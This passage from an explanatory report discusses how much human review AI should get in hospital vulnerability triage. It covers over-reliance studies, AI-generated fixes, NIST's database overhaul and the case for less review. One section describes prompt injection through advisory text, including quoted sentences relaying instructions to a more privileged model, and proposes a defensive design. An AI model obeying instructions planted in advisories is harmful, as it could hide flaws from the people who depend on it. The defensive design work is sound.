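The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A triage tool that closes an advisory with one click but requires a written justification to keep it open would therefore encourage people to close advisories that should stay open, which is the more dangerous mistake.

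The kind of explanation may matter too. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sort simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation:

| What the tool showed | Correct decisions | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence level | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| A short explanation in plain language | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
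| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| A confidence level, with an explanation on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Plain-language explanations were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The study had only 24 participants and no group working without explanations, so it can't show that any of these formats was better than none. It does suggest that a closed advisory could usefully include a line such as "This would be urgent if the server were reachable from the internet". A reviewer can check whether the server is reachable without redoing the whole analysis. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone.

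Experts may be less prone to over-reliance than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that didn't. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine had used paid online participants with little reason to check the advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than members of the public of following wrong AI advice on an easy task.

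But Bono's participants were professionals doing a realistic task, and their pay depended on accuracy. They still missed far more threats when the agent called them harmless. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how such signals affect analysts' decisions. No published experiment appears to have planted wrong verdicts in a queue of security advisories. A hospital could run such an experiment by occasionally adding a known urgent advisory to the closed pile and recording whether reviewers catch it.

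### Applying a fix

Some companies already use AI to write many of their fixes. Chris Nims of Capital One, a US bank, told the CVE forum that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no changes, but that people still reviewed them. Review is needed to catch the other 20%. A fix that leaves the flaw open is especially harmful because the team may close the advisory and stop looking.

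How much review a fix needs depends on what would happen if it failed. An administrator can approve all automatic browser updates in advance, because a bad update affects one program and is usually easy to reverse. A patch for the server that stores medical scans needs a test and a person's approval, because an outage could delay a diagnosis. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Poireault that AI might be suitable for fixing flaws in laboratories and test environments, but not yet in production systems.

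An emergency may leave no time for a person to approve each action. A team can still make the decisions itself by agreeing on rules in advance, such as "if attackers are using a flaw in an internet-facing server and no patch is available, disconnect the server". Ordinary software can then check KEV and the inventory and carry out the rule.

#### Limits on the model that reads advisories

Filters and training reduce prompt injection but don't eliminate it. The model that reads outside text should therefore have no power to act, so that a successful attack can produce only a wrong answer. The hospital could divide the work like this:

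1. A simple program downloads the advisory and approved linked pages, and removes hidden text.
2. The model reads them. It has no passwords and can't run commands, send messages or open web pages.
3. The model returns only fixed fields, such as a product name, a version range, eight CVSS values and the sentences that support them.
4. Ordinary software checks the format, finds the quoted sentences in the original, and looks up KEV, EPSS and the inventory.
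5. The software applies the hospital's rules for ranking and closing advisories, and sends the remaining decisions to staff.
6. A separate patching system installs only updates that an administrator or an existing rule has approved.

Closing an advisory counts as an action here. A model that could close tickets directly would give an attacker a way to hide a flaw, even if it had no other tools. The quoted sentences should also go only to human reviewers, because an attacker could use them to pass instructions to a second model with more permissions.

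With this design, a false statement in the advisory can still lead the model to choose a wrong CVSS value. The design also makes the model less useful, because the model can't investigate on its own. When a team needs an AI agent to reproduce a flaw, the agent can run in a disposable environment with no connection to the hospital's network, and a person or a separate program can examine the result.

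### Publishing a score that others will reuse

A wrong score in a public database can spread to many organisations without anyone reading it. Swarnam, quoted in IT Brief New Zealand, predicts that people will increasingly not be "the primary consumers of NVD data", as security platforms and AI agents collect it automatically. Software will usually accept an odd score that an analyst might have questioned.

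Review by the CNA matters more now that NIST no longer routinely rescores flaws that a CNA has scored. If a CNA publishes a model's score without review, nobody may check it before other organisations act on it. Participants in the CVE forum said AI had already reduced the work of drafting and enriching CVE records.

In August 2026, NIST asked the public how to handle such problems. Its request for information contained 30 questions in seven areas, and comments closed on 13 October. *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), from ANSI, the body that coordinates US standards, summarises several questions about human oversight. NIST asked which tasks suit AI, which need human review, and what controls would catch mistaken automated fixes. According to CyberScoop's *NIST wants to overhaul its vulnerability database for the AI age*, it also asked how to make AI-driven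 decisions transparent and auditable. The request doesn't specify which tasks NIST will automate or set a date for changes.

The most detailed advice for people answering NIST came from disclose.io, a project that promotes vulnerability disclosure. Its post *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026) suggested asking for:

- published error rates
- labels that separate human-reviewed data from AI-generated data
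- a way to appeal against wrong data, with a stated response time
- human review of anything that affects compliance decisions

The last request would cover a large share of the NVD, because government and payment-card security assessments use its data. Labeling records would take less work than reviewing them all, but labels help only if scanners and other tools pass them on with the score. The post also warns that models trained on earlier AI-generated records could repeat and compound the mistakes in those records. Labels would let developers leave such records out of the training data.

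Other responses went beyond review. Swarnam wanted records to state whether a fix exists, which versions contain it and where that information came from. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, proposed four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE ecosystem.

Official guidance supports both automation and human review. CISA encourages organisations to automate their own prioritisation, while the CVE Program's pilot for AI companies requires a person to check each finding. These positions are compatible because an organisation can correct its own queue much more easily than it can recall a public record.

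### The case for less human review

Review takes time that defenders may not have. Under CISA's June directive, US agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. At the CVE forum, Nims argued that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. Several participants said the number of reports was forcing them to fix first and evaluate later, and many described burnout. A tired reviewer with hundreds of closures to approve may add delay without catching many mistakes.

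Bono's results also support giving the agent more responsibility. Analysts working alone found 79% of the malicious emails. At that rate, the hospital's staff would find about 40 of the 50 urgent advisories after reading all 1,000. With the model, they would read only the 345 it flagged, 45 of them urgent. If they recognised 88% of those 45, they would again find about 40. At ten minutes per advisory, reading would take 58 hours instead of 167.

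The gain was even larger in the experiment, where analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when the agent filtered out harmless ones. Bono attributes about 83% of that gain to analysts not reading the emails the agent had cleared. The 6.5-fold gain assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, the gain was about threefold. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, but even a threefold gain would matter a great deal to an overworked team.

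These are good reasons to let a model sort the queue and to stop asking people to approve every step, but weaker reasons to let it close advisories unchecked. The hospital could use 26 of the 109 hours it saved to read the 155 closures that it couldn't confirm from its inventory. It could save more time by turning on automatic updates wherever a failed update would do little harm, since staff don't need to rank a flaw that the next update will fix.
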